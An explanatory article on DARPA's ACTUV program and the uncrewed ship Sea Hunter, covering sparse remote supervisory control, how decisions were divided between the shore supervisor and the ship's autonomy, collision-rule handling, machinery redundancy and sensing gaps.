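# Sparse Remote Supervisory Control in DARPA's ACTUV Program and the Navy's Sea Hunter

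## What DARPA meant by sparse remote supervisory control

The Anti-Submarine Warfare Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel program (ACTUV) was a project of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops new technology for the US Department of Defense. It ran from 2010 to 2018 and produced one uncrewed ship, Sea Hunter. DARPA wanted such ships to leave an American pier, cross an ocean, follow a foreign submarine for weeks and come home. A supervisor on shore would set the mission and check on it from time to time, but would not steer. DARPA called this arrangement "sparse remote supervisory control". The agency transferred Sea Hunter to the Office of Naval Research, the Navy's science office, in January 2018, according to its announcement *ACTUV “Sea Hunter” Prototype Transitions to Office of Naval Research* (2018).

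The program targeted diesel-electric submarines, which run on batteries under water and are so quiet that navies have great trouble finding them. Following one is easier than finding one if the follower doesn't need to stay hidden. According to *US plans crewless automated ghost-frigates* (Page, 2010), an article in The Register, an uncrewed ship would pick up a submarine as it put to sea, or at some other known position, then track it with loud sonar pulses. DARPA accepted that the submarine's crew would hear them. The ship's job was "continuous overt trail", which means openly following a submarine without a break once somebody has detected it. A nuclear submarine can sometimes outrun a surface ship, but a diesel-electric submarine has battery power for roughly one sprint, after which it can barely move.

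This mission also determined how long the ship had to stay at sea. According to Shephard Media's *SAIC to develop autonomous unmanned surface vessel concept for DARPA*, the design studies called for a vessel that could track a submarine over its entire deployment. The submarine's captain, not the US Navy, would therefore decide when the trail ended.

### From studies to Sea Hunter

DARPA began work on the idea a year before it announced the program. In fiscal year 2009 it spent $2.4 million on concept designs and a first analysis of how the Navy might use such a ship, then called the Extremely Long Endurance Surface Vessel, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010). Judging by that name, endurance may have come before the submarine mission. In February 2010 the agency invited companies to a conference about the program in Arlington, Virginia, according to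 *Unmanned U.S. frigates to stalk submarines* (2010).

Six companies took part in phase 1. One of them, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), had six months and $2 million to run wargames, survey the available technology and draw up a concept design with a plan for building it. DARPA's outline, reprinted in Nanowerk's *Futuristic robot ship tracks enemy subs*, set phase 2 for design, phase 3 for construction and phase 4 for testing. SAIC won the contract for all three later phases on August 14, 2012, for $58,485,318. It proposed a trimaran, which has a main hull with a smaller one on either side. According to DARPA's *ASW Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel (ACTUV) Phase 2* (2012), the phase 1 studies showed that this shape suited the job. SAIC then split into two companies, one of which, Leidos, kept the ACTUV work.

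DARPA expected to have a prototype at sea by the middle of 2015 (Rees, *DARPA Awards Contract to Science Applications International for Sub-Tracking USV*, 2012). The shipyard in Portland, Oregon, launched it on January 27, 2016, and DARPA christened it Sea Hunter that April. The ship is 132 feet long (Government Executive, *Defense Christens First Robot Ghost Ship*, 2016). Scott Littlefield, who managed the program for DARPA, told reporters that it displaces 135 to 140 tons fully loaded, including about 40 tons of fuel, and that its two diesel engines were to drive it at 26 or 27 knots. He said it had the range to reach anywhere in the world from US territory (DARPA, *ACTUV Christening Embargoed Media Roundtable*, 2016).

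Leidos designed the ship around what Littlefield called a notional 70-day mission. The ship would leave port, sail to a point in the ocean, loiter there, track and trail a submarine, and return. The actual duration would depend on fuel use. The ship would run out of fuel much sooner if it traveled at top speed the whole way, and it might stay out longer if it loitered more.

### The concept in 2010 and 2011

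The phrase "sparse remote supervisory control" dates from the start of the program. In the budget document of February 2010, which misprints "sparse" as "spares", DARPA listed the autonomy needed for independent deployment under such control among the program's key technical areas. A fuller description followed in October, when the first contracts went out. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Unmanned surface vessel able to track quiet enemy submarines* (2010) reported that a supervisor on shore would use an intermittent beyond-line-of-sight link to give the vessel high-level mission objectives and monitor how well it carried them out. Such a link, usually by satellite, works when ship and supervisor are too far apart for direct radio.

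"Remote" means that the person in charge is not on board. In October 2010 that meant on shore, though the February announcement had also allowed for an operator on another ship. "Supervisory" means that this person assigns a task and monitors it while the autonomy system, the software and sensors on board, plans the route, avoids collisions and carries out the task. "Sparse", the vaguest of the three terms, refers to how much attention the supervisor gives. Neither the October description nor the solicitation a year later gives a figure for this, either in hours between contacts or in ships per supervisor.

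In a later picture caption for the christening, DARPA (2016) promised voyages of months without a crew member aboard but "under human supervision at all times". This is hard to reconcile with an intermittent link if supervision means watching, but not if it means that somebody is always responsible for the ship and can redirect it once the link is up. Littlefield's account to reporters the day before the christening is close to this second meaning. He described a person at the end of the satellite link who monitors the ship and controls it through mission planning "rather than actually piloting the vessel".

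In December 2011 DARPA published its final call for proposals for phases 2 to 4, under the number DARPA-BAA-12-19. The public notice, DARPA's *ASW Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel (ACTUV) Phases 2 through 4* (2011), gives three objectives:

1. Design, build and demonstrate an experimental vessel from a clean sheet, on the assumption that no person steps aboard at any point in its operating cycle.
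2. Demonstrate that an independently deploying naval vessel under sparse remote supervisory control is technically viable, and so open the way to a new class of maritime system.
3. Demonstrate a "game-changing" ability to hunt submarines, and move it quickly into the Navy.

The program therefore set out to prove that sparse supervision could work. The notice gives no measure for the second objective, such as a number of days alone at sea or a limit on how often the supervisor may step in. DARPA's other descriptions of the same goal come closest to providing one. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) describes operating ships this way at "theater or global ranges", and the agency's program page, *ACTUV*, describes missions that cover thousands of kilometers and last for months.

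### Piloting, supervision and full autonomy

The Navy had used uncrewed boats for a couple of decades before ACTUV, but they were small, and a crewed ship had to carry them. Sailors launched the boat from their ship, piloted it from there by remote control and hoisted it back aboard. The boat could only support whatever that ship was doing. Whenever Littlefield explained ACTUV, he contrasted it with this practice. Sea Hunter would go from the pier to its objective and back with no host ship, and DARPA "didn't want to simply build a remote control boat". He told reporters that under sparse supervision a human was still in control, but was "not joy-sticking the vessel around".

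A robot lawnmower illustrates the difference between remote piloting, supervision and full autonomy. An owner who steers it with a handset, watching every turn, is piloting it remotely. An owner who sets it to cut the back lawn, leaves for work and checks an app at lunchtime is supervising it. The mower steers itself around the flower beds, but the owner chose the lawn and can send it to a different one. With full autonomy, the mower would determine which lawns to cut and when, and nobody would assign the work or check on it.

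DARPA planned for a human supervisor to choose the mission and check on the vessel only occasionally. It kept remote piloting, in which someone off the vessel directly controls its course and speed, as a second mode. In *Wanted* (2015), published a year before the christening, DARPA wrote that a person could pilot the vessel remotely "should the mission or specific circumstances require it", and it repeated this in 2016. It never planned for the vessel to operate without any human supervision. Press coverage sometimes blurred this. Page's article of February 2010 opens with a ship that can cruise for months or years "without human input", although a few lines later it quotes DARPA's description of communications as "intermittent".

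### Why supervision had to be sparse

Distance was one reason for keeping remote control sparse. A boat piloted from a nearby ship can go only where a crewed ship also goes, and ACTUV was supposed to spare crewed ships the trip. A vessel crossing an ocean alone receives its commands over a long-distance link, and anyone steering it remotely needs that link to hold whenever another ship is close. DARPA assumed from the start that the link would be intermittent. Littlefield told Aitoro (2017), in *DARPA's Scott Littlefield shares the latest on drones at sea*, that the aim was for the vessel to make long voyages safely "without being in constant communication with a human operator".

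DARPA also wanted to save money. Trailing submarines ties up expensive warships, and a cheap vessel could take over the work. DARPA's target was $20 million a ship in series production, and Littlefield said the first one cost $22 million to $23 million to build, excluding design and software. He estimated the running cost at $15,000 to $20,000 a day. The Register (2015) compared the same estimate with $700,000 a day for a destroyer, which makes the destroyer at least 35 times as expensive to run.

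That ratio needs some care because the ACTUV figure came from a cost model made before the ship had been to sea, and a destroyer does many things besides following submarines. Littlefield did not break the figure down, so it is unclear how much of it would pay for people on shore. But the saving depends on a supervisor being able to leave the ship alone for long stretches. If somebody had to steer by joystick for all seventy days, or 1,680 hours, the Navy would need a full rotation of watchkeepers for each ship, which would move the bridge crew ashore rather than eliminate it. Antanitus (2016), in *Maritime Autonomy*, an article for the Navy's magazine CHIPS, calls ships under sparse remote supervisory control the next necessary leap if the service is to cut its personnel drastically.

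The third reason was the ship's design. DARPA told its designers to assume that nobody would step aboard at any point in the operating cycle. A conventional ship devotes a great deal of room and weight to bunks, galleys, passageways and the safety margins that keep its crew alive. One such margin is reserve buoyancy, the watertight volume above the waterline that keeps a damaged ship afloat. Without a crew to accommodate, designers could relax these constraints, and DARPA hoped to gain speed, endurance and payload out of proportion to the vessel's size and cost.

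A navy can also risk losing a ship with no crew. A captain would normally think it dangerous to stay close above a hostile submarine while making noise, since in a war the submarine might fire first. Page reasoned that a submarine that fired on an ACTUV would have sunk a cheap robot, and would then have to drain its batteries in one dash away from the wreck, with ships and aircraft already on their way. Six years later, Littlefield was more guarded, saying that Sea Hunter "isn't exactly expendable", but that losing some ships of its kind would be acceptable in an all-out war.

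The no-person-aboard rule is best read as covering the ship's time at sea. The February 2010 announcement ruled out human maintenance for months at a time while the ship was under way, but DARPA also wanted efficient maintenance between deployments, which requires people to board the ship. Sea Hunter as built has interior spaces that technicians can reach, but no accommodation for a permanent crew.

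Because the ship has no crew and only an intermittent link, the autonomy system has to handle whatever happens between contacts, as officers would on a crewed ship with a broken radio. On its program page, DARPA named three things the system would have to manage: keeping the ship's machinery running reliably, dealing with an intelligent adversary (the submarine's captain, who will try to shake off the trail), and obeying maritime law.

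The most important law was the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, known as COLREGS. When two vessels approach each other, the rules determine which one must give way and how. The other normally keeps its course and speed so that its movements are predictable. Deciding which vessel gives way is mostly a matter of geometry, as Littlefield told reporters, and suits a computer better than other parts of the rules do. The answer can also depend on whether the other vessel is under power or sail, which radar is poor at distinguishing, and COLREGS requires "a proper lookout by sight and hearing", which crews have always kept with their own eyes and ears.

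## Decisions reserved for the remote supervisor

The day before Sea Hunter's christening in April 2016, DARPA held a telephone roundtable for reporters. Littlefield's answers there are the fullest public account of how the ship and its supervisor would divide decisions. Sydney Freedberg of the news site Breaking Defense asked which decisions the ship could make and which required a human. Littlefield replied that it operates "within some defined bounds of decisions that it's allowed to make". He did not list the bounds but described a sample mission.

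Freedberg's report for Breaking Defense contrasts Sea Hunter, whose supervisor would issue only general orders, with the Predator, an aircraft that a person on the ground flies continuously. Other outlets described a more independent ship. Stewart (2016) wrote for Reuters that it would cruise for two or three months without anyone controlling it remotely, and the US Naval Institute (USNI) reported that it had to deploy for 60 to 90 days without human control. Both descriptions are right only if "control" means steering and excludes giving orders, because in Littlefield's example the ship doesn't go anywhere until a human sends it.

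### From loiter to search to trail

A human first decides that the ship should go to a particular place in the ocean, loiter there and wait for further instructions. The ship's autonomy system then plans the waypoints (the positions that mark out the route) and steers around other vessels on the way. Littlefield did not mention anyone ashore approving the route.

The ship waits at the loiter point. Littlefield said a human "would have to intervene" to give it a specific mission, such as going to another point and starting to search for a submarine. He didn't say how long the ship might wait for that second order or what it would do if none came.

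In the contractor's earlier concept, the human chose a specific submarine at this stage. Naval Technology's *SAIC's design for the ACTUV is fully modular* describes the plan before SAIC split in 2013. The ship stays in a "loiter box" until the commander of the anti-submarine operation sends it tracking data and directs it to a target submarine. In Littlefield's version, the human chooses only where to look, and the ship has to find a submarine there.

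The ship then searches by itself. On a crewed warship, sonar operators judge whether an echo or a faint noise comes from a submarine. Raytheon supplied Sea Hunter's main search sonar and, according to Shephard Media's *Raytheon to supply MS3 for ACTUV programme*, designed it to search, detect, filter threats, and locate and track a contact without a human operator.

Littlefield said that once the ship detects a submarine, "it would get into trail", and he mentioned no human decision between the two steps. He also confirmed to Freedberg that the ship could sweep an area autonomously and then report back that it had found something. The supervisor therefore gets a message around this time, but nothing in the exchange suggests that the ship waits for a reply.

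During the trail the ship also chooses its own tactics. The 2010 description in Military & Aerospace Electronics has it adapting them to the target's behavior and the conditions at sea. In a project that DARPA sponsored at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, engineers worked on how it might do this against a submarine captain who was trying to escape, possibly with help from other boats on the surface. They treated the encounter as a game between two opponents:

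- **When the ship has lost the submarine**, a pursuit-evasion model guides the attempt to find it again.
- **While the ship is trailing**, a leader-follower model applies. The software first looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. It then refines the ship's strategy using a Stackelberg equilibrium, which takes account of the order of moves: one side commits to a move and the other responds.

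The engineers planned to test the method on surrogate boats before moving it to the ACTUV vessel. A supervisor who checked in only occasionally could hardly have made these choices, since a submarine can turn or change speed between contacts.

### The rule on changing missions

According to Littlefield, the ship could complete an assigned mission without human intervention, but any change of mission would come "in response to human commands".

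The change from search to trail is the hardest case for this rule. The order to search is better read as already covering the trail, so the ship can start following a submarine without asking the supervisor for permission. Littlefield stated the rule together with an example of what the ship could do within a defined mission, and that example included both searching and trailing. The case is hard because a searching ship covers an area, while a trailing ship goes wherever the submarine goes, perhaps for weeks. If these were separate missions, the ship would break the rule as soon as it started to follow.

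A practical concern also supports this reading. DARPA expected the link to be intermittent, and the ship's sonar would alert the submarine. If the ship had to wait for approval, the submarine might be gone before the answer arrived.

On this reading, how much control the rule gives the supervisor depends on how broad the orders are. An order to go to a point and wait leaves the ship very little to decide, while an order to search an area and trail what it finds could be the last human decision for a month. A supervisor who wanted to approve each trail would need to order the ship to search, report and wait for approval, and Littlefield did not say whether the system offered such an order.

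The line between changing a mission and changing a plan is also unclear. In SAIC's concept, as Naval Technology describes it, the ship automatically adjusts its mission plan when it reaches the target area, using the weather, the geography and updates from the Navy's wider anti-submarine network. If an update moved the submarine's estimated position by 50 miles, the change might count as a new plan for the same mission, which nobody would have to order. The ship could probably also return to searching without a new order if it lost the submarine, because the Jet Propulsion Laboratory describes reacquiring and trailing as modes of the ship's software, although its description doesn't cover permission.

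### If the ship follows the wrong contact

Because the order to search also authorizes the ship to trail what it finds, the ship can act on a mistaken detection before any human knows about it. It might follow something that isn't a submarine, such as a false echo, or a submarine that belongs to an ally or a neutral country. Littlefield wasn't asked about either case, so the consequences have to be worked out from the rest of the design.

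Following a false echo would mostly waste time and fuel, though the real target might leave the area in the meantime. Following the wrong country's submarine could do more harm. Because the trail was overt, the submarine's crew would know they were being followed. A neutral government might well protest. An allied submarine would lose its concealment, because anyone who saw Sea Hunter on the surface could probably guess that a submarine was beneath it.

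SAIC's concept included a human check only after the ship had closed in. The ship would first find the target's approximate position with a long-range sonar, then track it more precisely with higher-frequency sonars and a towed array of magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields. Once it had matched the submarine's path at close range, it would use a very high-frequency sonar to make an acoustic image, classify the submarine from it and send the information to the commander. The commander could then correct any mistake they saw, but the ship would already have been following the submarine, probably with the submarine's crew listening.

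How long the error lasted would depend on the link. As a hypothetical example, if twelve hours passed before a human could respond and the submarine was moving at 5 knots, the ship would follow it for 60 nautical miles.

Because the ship is unarmed, a supervisor can usually undo this kind of mistake by ordering it away. In wartime, the greater risk would come from the ship's report. SAIC's commander could order other forces to attack based on that report, and a wrong classification that the commander missed could kill a crew. Human review therefore matters much more before an attack order than at the start of the trail.

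### Remote piloting as an override

A supervisor who disliked what the ship was doing could send it a new mission or intervene more directly by piloting it remotely, which was DARPA's second mode. DARPA gave no examples of when a supervisor would need to pilot the ship, but Naval Technology gives the example of leaving a harbor. It also reports that SAIC's software could switch instantly between remote and autonomous control.

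It is less clear what equipment the pilot would have used. According to Shephard Media's *ACTUV demonstrator continues testing*, the Remote Supervisory Control Station (RSCS), the console for monitoring Sea Hunter and sending it missions, allowed "remote control of the vessel" and new tasking, from ashore or afloat. "Remote control" could mean direct steering or only supervision. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA-developed submarine hunter enters testing* (2016) states that the ship could operate autonomously under supervision "or be teleoperated", but it doesn't mention the console.

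Leidos used separate equipment for direct control and for supervising autonomous travel on another vessel, a Marine Corps landing craft. According to Barton and Brintzinghoffer's *SEA HUNTER and Maritime Autonomous Behaviors* (2018), an operator with a handheld controller steered the craft between the shore and a loiter point, staying within line of sight. The craft then traveled autonomously to the next loiter point while a single operator ashore monitored it by satellite from an RSCS. Sea Hunter might have left harbor in a similar way, but the slides don't show that it did.

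Piloting would have been much harder in mid-ocean over an intermittent link, whereas a new mission order needs only one short message. The order was therefore probably the more useful override far from shore, and piloting made most sense near a port or a crewed vessel. Sea Hunter also had a line-of-sight radio, which would have suited close-range piloting.

Littlefield told reporters that, as a further safeguard during the trials, a qualified operator would ride in a removable cockpit and could take manual control if the autonomy system did something unexpected. DARPA didn't intend to keep this arrangement. At the christening, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work pointed out the big bolts on the pilothouse and said that it could come off (Pellerin, 2016). A fully operational ship would have no onboard controls that a person could use, which Littlefield presented as protection against theft.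 A friendly crew couldn't board and take the helm either, so any override would have to come over a communications link.

### Who decided what

The table separates what the sources state directly from inferences based on those statements. Where the evidence comes from SAIC's earlier concept, DARPA may have intended something different in 2016.

| Decision | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Send the ship to a loiter point | Supervisor | Documented: DARPA |
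| Plan the route there | Ship | Documented: DARPA |
| Start a search | Supervisor | Documented: DARPA |
| Judge that a contact is a submarine | Ship | Inferred from the roundtable and the sonar's design |
| Start a trail | Ship, under the search order | Documented; that it needed no further approval is inferred |
| Choose tactics during the trail | Ship | Documented: Military & Aerospace Electronics |
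| Order an attack or continue the trail | Anti-submarine commander | Documented for SAIC's concept only: Naval Technology |
| End a trail by ordering a new mission | Supervisor | Inferred from the mission-change rule |
| End a trail without an order | Unknown | Unsaid |
| Switch to remote piloting | Supervisor | The mode is documented; who could invoke it is inferred |
| Fire a weapon | Nobody | Documented: the ship was unarmed |

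The "supervisor" may be more than one person. SAIC's concept had a single operator, who monitored several ships from a communications center and sent them infrequent commands, and a commander, who chose targets and decided what to do about them. Littlefield referred only to "a human being". DARPA's christening announcement quoted him as saying that sailors would decide "how, when and where" to use the new capability, but the quotation doesn't specify which sailor would make which decision.

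The largest gap is how a trail ends. Littlefield's example stops with the ship following a submarine. Under his rule, sending the ship home or back to a loiter point would be a change of mission and require a human command. SAIC's commander could likewise leave the ship in place, in the hope that the submarine's captain would give up and return to port. But a ship might have to break off while out of contact, for instance because it is running low on fuel or the submarine has entered another country's territorial waters. If the rule had no exceptions, the ship would keep following until somebody ordered it to stop. A supervisor could prevent some of these cases by including a boundary or a fuel reserve in the original order. Littlefield's "defined bounds" might have included such limits, but he gave no examples.

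The Sea Hunter prototype was unarmed, so its supervisor had no decisions to make about weapons. AFCEA's *DARPA Christens New Sea Robot Vessel Sea Hunter* says its designers had not intended it to carry any. Pellerin reported that Work told the christening audience the Navy might put four or six missiles on a later ship, and asked them to imagine 50 such vessels under a flotilla commander. According to Stewart, Work also said that humans would make any decision to use offensive lethal force. The word "offensive" leaves open whether an armed ship might defend itself without human approval.

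## What the ship handled without a human

Between contacts with its supervisor, Sea Hunter had to do the work of a bridge watch and an engine-room crew. Antanitus, a manager at Leidos, divided that work into four jobs: sensing the ship's surroundings and the condition of its own systems, choosing which machinery and sensors to run, avoiding other ships and obstacles, and carrying out the mission. He thought most of the program's risk lay in the software for these jobs, not in building the ship.

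### From radar echoes to rudder commands

The ship found other vessels mainly by radar. At DARPA's 2016 roundtable, Littlefield listed two Furuno radars that worked in different frequency bands and a smaller third radar. He wanted the overlap so that the ship could still avoid traffic if some sensors failed. The ship also used the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which vessels over 300 tons are supposed to broadcast their position and type. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the ship had GPS and inertial navigation, which tracks movement from measured accelerations, to determine its own position.

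A radar produces echoes, but a route planner needs a list of vessels with their courses and speeds. Meyers and McCord (2022), in *Towards A COLREGs Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel in a Constrained Channel*, describe this conversion for a different autonomous vessel, which they ran on the Charles River in Boston. Their software uses official charts to remove land echoes and groups the rest into tracks of moving vessels. A Kalman filter then corrects a prediction of each vessel's motion with every new radar measurement, giving an estimate of where the vessel is now and where it will be in a few minutes. Sea Hunter's software needed the same kind of estimate, though its method may have differed.

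The National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) at Carnegie Mellon University wrote the path planner. According to NREC's *Path Planning for Autonomous Vessel*, the planner combined sensor data, charted hazards and the ship's own position, speed and heading into a model of the surroundings. It allowed for how quickly the ship could turn and accelerate, because ships are much less maneuverable than cars. The mission supplied coordinates to visit or the edges of an area to patrol. The planner then worked out which COLREGS situation applied and looked for the best safe course. It could handle waypoints very far apart and keep the ship inside a box while it loitered.

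The planner also obeyed operational rules that could change with the situation, the mission and "the discretion of the local captain", as NREC put it. NREC didn't explain who the captain of an unmanned ship was, but it may have meant the supervisor or the operator who rode in the cockpit during trials. Either way, such rules would have let a human make the ship more cautious in advance, without steering it.

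According to Antanitus, Sea Hunter ran several decision engines at the same time, and arbitration logic chose the best of their decisions. Standard interfaces separated each engine from the rest of the software, so Leidos could replace one without rewriting the others.

Leidos built the system partly from existing code. One source was CARACaS (Control Architecture for Robotic Agent Command and Sensing), which NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed in the 1990s for its Mars rover project. That work was good preparation for sparse supervision, because nobody can steer a rover by joystick when radio signals take minutes to reach Mars. Engineers had since adapted CARACaS for several uncrewed boats. The other source was the NREC engine from DARPA's Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless cars. Both were probably among the engines that competed on board, although Antanitus doesn't say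 so directly.

He doesn't explain how the arbitration logic ranked its options either. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method for autonomous vessels. The software simulates a limited set of course and speed changes and gives each one a penalty, which rises with the risk of collision, any breach of COLREGS and the effort of the maneuver. It then picks the option with the lowest penalty. Sea Hunter's logic may have worked similarly.

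The last step was to move the controls. On the 42-foot surrogate boat that Leidos used for early tests, the autonomy system sent its commands to the boat's autopilot, which worked the rudder and engines. Littlefield said the surrogate ran basically the same software as Sea Hunter.

### One crossing under COLREGS

Suppose Sea Hunter is heading north at 10 knots in clear weather. A cargo ship six nautical miles to the northeast is heading west, also at 10 knots. NOAA's *U.S. Coast Pilot 4, Navigation Rules* (2022) contains the rules for this hypothetical encounter.

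The software must first determine whether the ships might collide. Under Rule 7, a risk of collision exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change. Both ships are equally far from the point where their tracks cross and are moving at the same speed, so the cargo ship stays northeast of Sea Hunter, at a bearing of 045°, while the distance shrinks. Because the two are moving at right angles, the gap closes at √(10² + 10²), or about 14 knots. They will collide in roughly 25 minutes.

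Next the software has to identify the type of encounter. One vessel is overtaking another if it comes up from more than 22.5° behind the other's beam, the line straight out from its side. Two vessels are meeting head-on if their courses are nearly opposite. Here the tracks cross at a right angle, so neither definition applies and the encounter is a crossing under Rule 15. That rule requires the vessel that has the other on its starboard (right) side to keep out of the way. Sea Hunter has the cargo ship to starboard, so it must give way, and the cargo ship must hold its course and speed.

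Sea Hunter must now act early and substantially. The change has to be large enough for the other crew to notice, and under Rule 8 Sea Hunter should avoid a series of small ones. If possible, it should also avoid crossing ahead of the cargo ship. The table compares some options for acting when the ships are 4 nautical miles apart. For simplicity, it assumes that each change happens instantly.

| Sea Hunter's action | Closest approach (nautical miles) | Result |
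|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 0 | Collision |
| Turn 30° to port | 1.0 | Crosses ahead of the cargo ship |
| Turn 30° to starboard | 1.0 | Passes behind the cargo ship |
| Turn 60° to starboard | 2.0 | Passes behind, with a longer detour |
| Slow to 5 knots | 1.3 | Passes behind, but the other crew may not notice the change |

The two 30° turns clear the cargo ship by the same distance, nearly twice the 1-kilometer margin that the surrogate boat kept in tests, so a planner couldn't choose between them on distance alone. COLREGS favors the turn to starboard. Once the cargo ship is clear, Sea Hunter can turn north again.

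A clear turn also helps the other ship's crew. In *Developing and Evaluating Safe Navigation of Autonomous Ships at Sea* (Touchton, 2016), Leidos's chief autonomy scientist argued that an autonomous ship should not only avoid collisions but also try not to surprise or alarm the crews of nearby vessels. An officer who can't tell that Sea Hunter is giving way might also maneuver, perhaps into its path.

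To choose between giving way and standing on, the software needed only positions, courses and speeds, which is why Littlefield called the choice "primarily a geometry kind of question". He was largely right for two ships under engine power in clear weather.

The ships' positions determine less of what Sea Hunter should do when the other ship is on its port (left) side. Sea Hunter must then hold its course, but Rule 17 allows it to act once it "becomes apparent" that the other vessel isn't giving way. The rule doesn't define this moment by distance or time. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that "safe distance" also has no standard numerical definition. Programmers therefore have to choose the numbers. If the ship waits too long, it may run out of room, but if it acts too soon, it may turn just as the other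 vessel does.

Littlefield said Sea Hunter's software would also avoid any vessel that tried to come within a threshold distance, which would make the ship harder to board and steal. He didn't say how the software reconciled this with the duty to hold course.

### Machinery with no engineer aboard

On a crewed ship, engineers decide which engines, generators and pumps to run and how to connect them. They call this arrangement a machinery line-up and change it when something fails or the ship needs a different speed. Antanitus wanted Sea Hunter's software to monitor the machinery and choose the line-up without an engineer.

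The ship had some backup machinery that the software could use if equipment failed. It had two diesel engines, each with its own gearbox and propeller shaft, so a fault in one set would not necessarily stop the other. The U.S. Naval Institute also lists two diesel generators and a bow thruster. The control software followed an industry standard for high availability, which aims to keep a system running almost continuously despite faults.

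But backup equipment only postpones a repair. Software can shut down a failing generator and start the other one, but it can't replace a broken pump. Each fault that needs a physical repair leaves the ship with less backup equipment, possibly for weeks.

The control software can also cause trouble. On Sea Hunter's voyage to Hawaii, an engine shut down in mid-ocean, and people from an escort ship had to board and correct a software setting (Pressman, 2019, *‘A.I., Captain’*). Pressman doesn't explain why nobody could do this remotely. A supervisor with a satellite link might hope to fix a wrong setting, so the incident suggests that the ship's remote access to its machinery was too limited, at least at that time.

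Leidos used more than 300 lessons from Sea Hunter to design a sister ship, Seahawk, with upgraded electrical systems. The company's vice president for maritime solutions told ASDNews (2021) that every mechanical and electrical system on Seahawk was configured to run for months without maintenance or a crew, which is a design goal rather than a result at sea.

The Navy has since tested engines for future uncrewed ships on land. NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024) reports that the last of six engine systems ran for 720 hours with no repairs, maintenance or other human intervention. This is good evidence that a diesel engine can run untouched for 30 days, but Sea Hunter's notional mission was 70 days, and its engines would also have had to run in waves and salt air.

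### What radar missed

In its March 2015 request for information, DARPA called radar a "90 percent solution" for detecting other ships but considered it less suitable for identifying what kind of ship it had detected. DARPA cited no test for the 90 percent number, which was probably a figure of speech and not a measured detection rate.

Which vessel must give way depends on the type of vessel as well as its position. Suppose the vessel in the crossing example is on Sea Hunter's port side. If it is under engine power, it must normally give way while Sea Hunter holds its course. But if it is sailing, fishing with nets or restricted in its ability to maneuver, Rule 18 requires Sea Hunter to give way. A ship that can't tell the difference may hold its course while the other crew, expecting it to give way, does the same. Benecki (2016), in *DARPA Christens (Mostly) Autonomous Vessel*, reported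 that Sea Hunter couldn't make this distinction when DARPA christened it.

Crews identify by sight what kind of vessel is nearby and what it is doing. At night, a sailing vessel may show a red light above a green one at the top of its mast, and a tug pulling a tow more than 200 meters long shows three white lights in a vertical line. By day, the same tug hoists a diamond, one of several "day shapes" that show what a vessel is doing.

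A ship that can't read these signals might take a tug and its barge on radar for two unrelated vessels with open water between them, when in fact a towline connects them. If it kept 1 kilometer away from every contact, it would still be safe in most cases, because it couldn't pass between the two unless they were more than 2 kilometers apart. A Leidos spokesman similarly told Benecki that in the open ocean, the ship could make up for what it couldn't interpret by keeping well away from all traffic. That is reasonable in empty water but much harder off San Diego, where the ship was due to be tested among sailing boats from dozens of marinas. The spokesman said that busy waters such as the Strait of Malacca were beyond the ship's scope for now.

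Sound matters most in fog, when Rule 19 requires a vessel that hears a fog signal apparently ahead of its beam to slow to the minimum speed at which it can hold its course, unless it has established that there is no risk of collision. Sea Hunter could not detect these signals. Littlefield said that experiments on a separate test platform had shown that automatic recognition of bells, whistles and gongs was feasible, but that DARPA hadn't yet added it to the ship.

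Fog also changes which vessel has to move, because the rules on giving way and standing on apply only when vessels are in sight of one another. When they aren't, Rule 19 gives neither vessel the right to stand on, and one that detects another by radar alone must take avoiding action if there is a risk of collision. An autonomous ship therefore has to judge visibility before choosing a rule, but radar works much the same whether or not a human could see the other vessel.

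Rule 5 requires a lookout by sight and hearing, so a ship with only radar could avoid every collision and still break the rule. It would also lack information that several other rules depend on. During the early trials, the operator in the removable cockpit provided this lookout. Once that operator was gone, occasional checks from shore couldn't replace a continuous lookout.

DARPA's request invited short proposals in three areas:

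- **Sensors:** cameras, infrared imagers and laser rangefinders that could image ships by day or night, including in haze, fog and rain, at distances of 4 to 15 kilometers.
- **Recognition software:** programs that could detect, track and classify ships in those images.
- **Lights and day shapes:** programs that could find these signals and work out their meaning.

A ship first recognized at 15 kilometers is about 34 minutes away at the closing speed in the crossing example. A ship first recognized at 4 kilometers is about nine minutes away, which still leaves enough time for an early turn. None of the three areas covered hearing, although DARPA quoted the requirement for a lookout "by sight and hearing" in the same announcement.

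### Which gaps have closed

The evidence of progress is strongest for recognizing vessel types. In 2016, Littlefield said that tests of improved cameras would begin in San Diego and that engineers were developing software to classify vessels from images. JPL Robotics' *Algorithm for Advanced CDAS for USV Autonomy* describes one such system, which combines a 360-degree camera head with a pair of cameras that estimate distance. The system tracks other vessels and sorts them by type for a planner that follows COLREGS.

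Work on the ship's sensing was still under way when the Navy took over. In January 2018, the Office of Naval Research planned further tests that included automating sensor data processing (DARPA, 2018). In slides from the same year, Barton and Brintzinghoffer listed advanced visible-light and infrared sensing as part of the Navy's program. In May 2019, Pressman reported that Sea Hunter used both cameras and radar to assess other craft and choose the correct maneuver, citing sailboats and powerboats as an example of why this mattered.

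Johns Hopkins APL's *Uncrewed Surface Vessel Perception* reports that the laboratory trained a recognition system on a large collection of ship images and judged it accurate enough to meet the international collision rules (COLREGS). The paper doesn't name Sea Hunter, but Barton and Brintzinghoffer list the laboratory as technical support for the ship's sensors and COLREGS work. Sea Hunter had therefore gained at least some ability to recognize vessel types by 2019. The paper gives no error rate, so it is unclear how often the ship was wrong.

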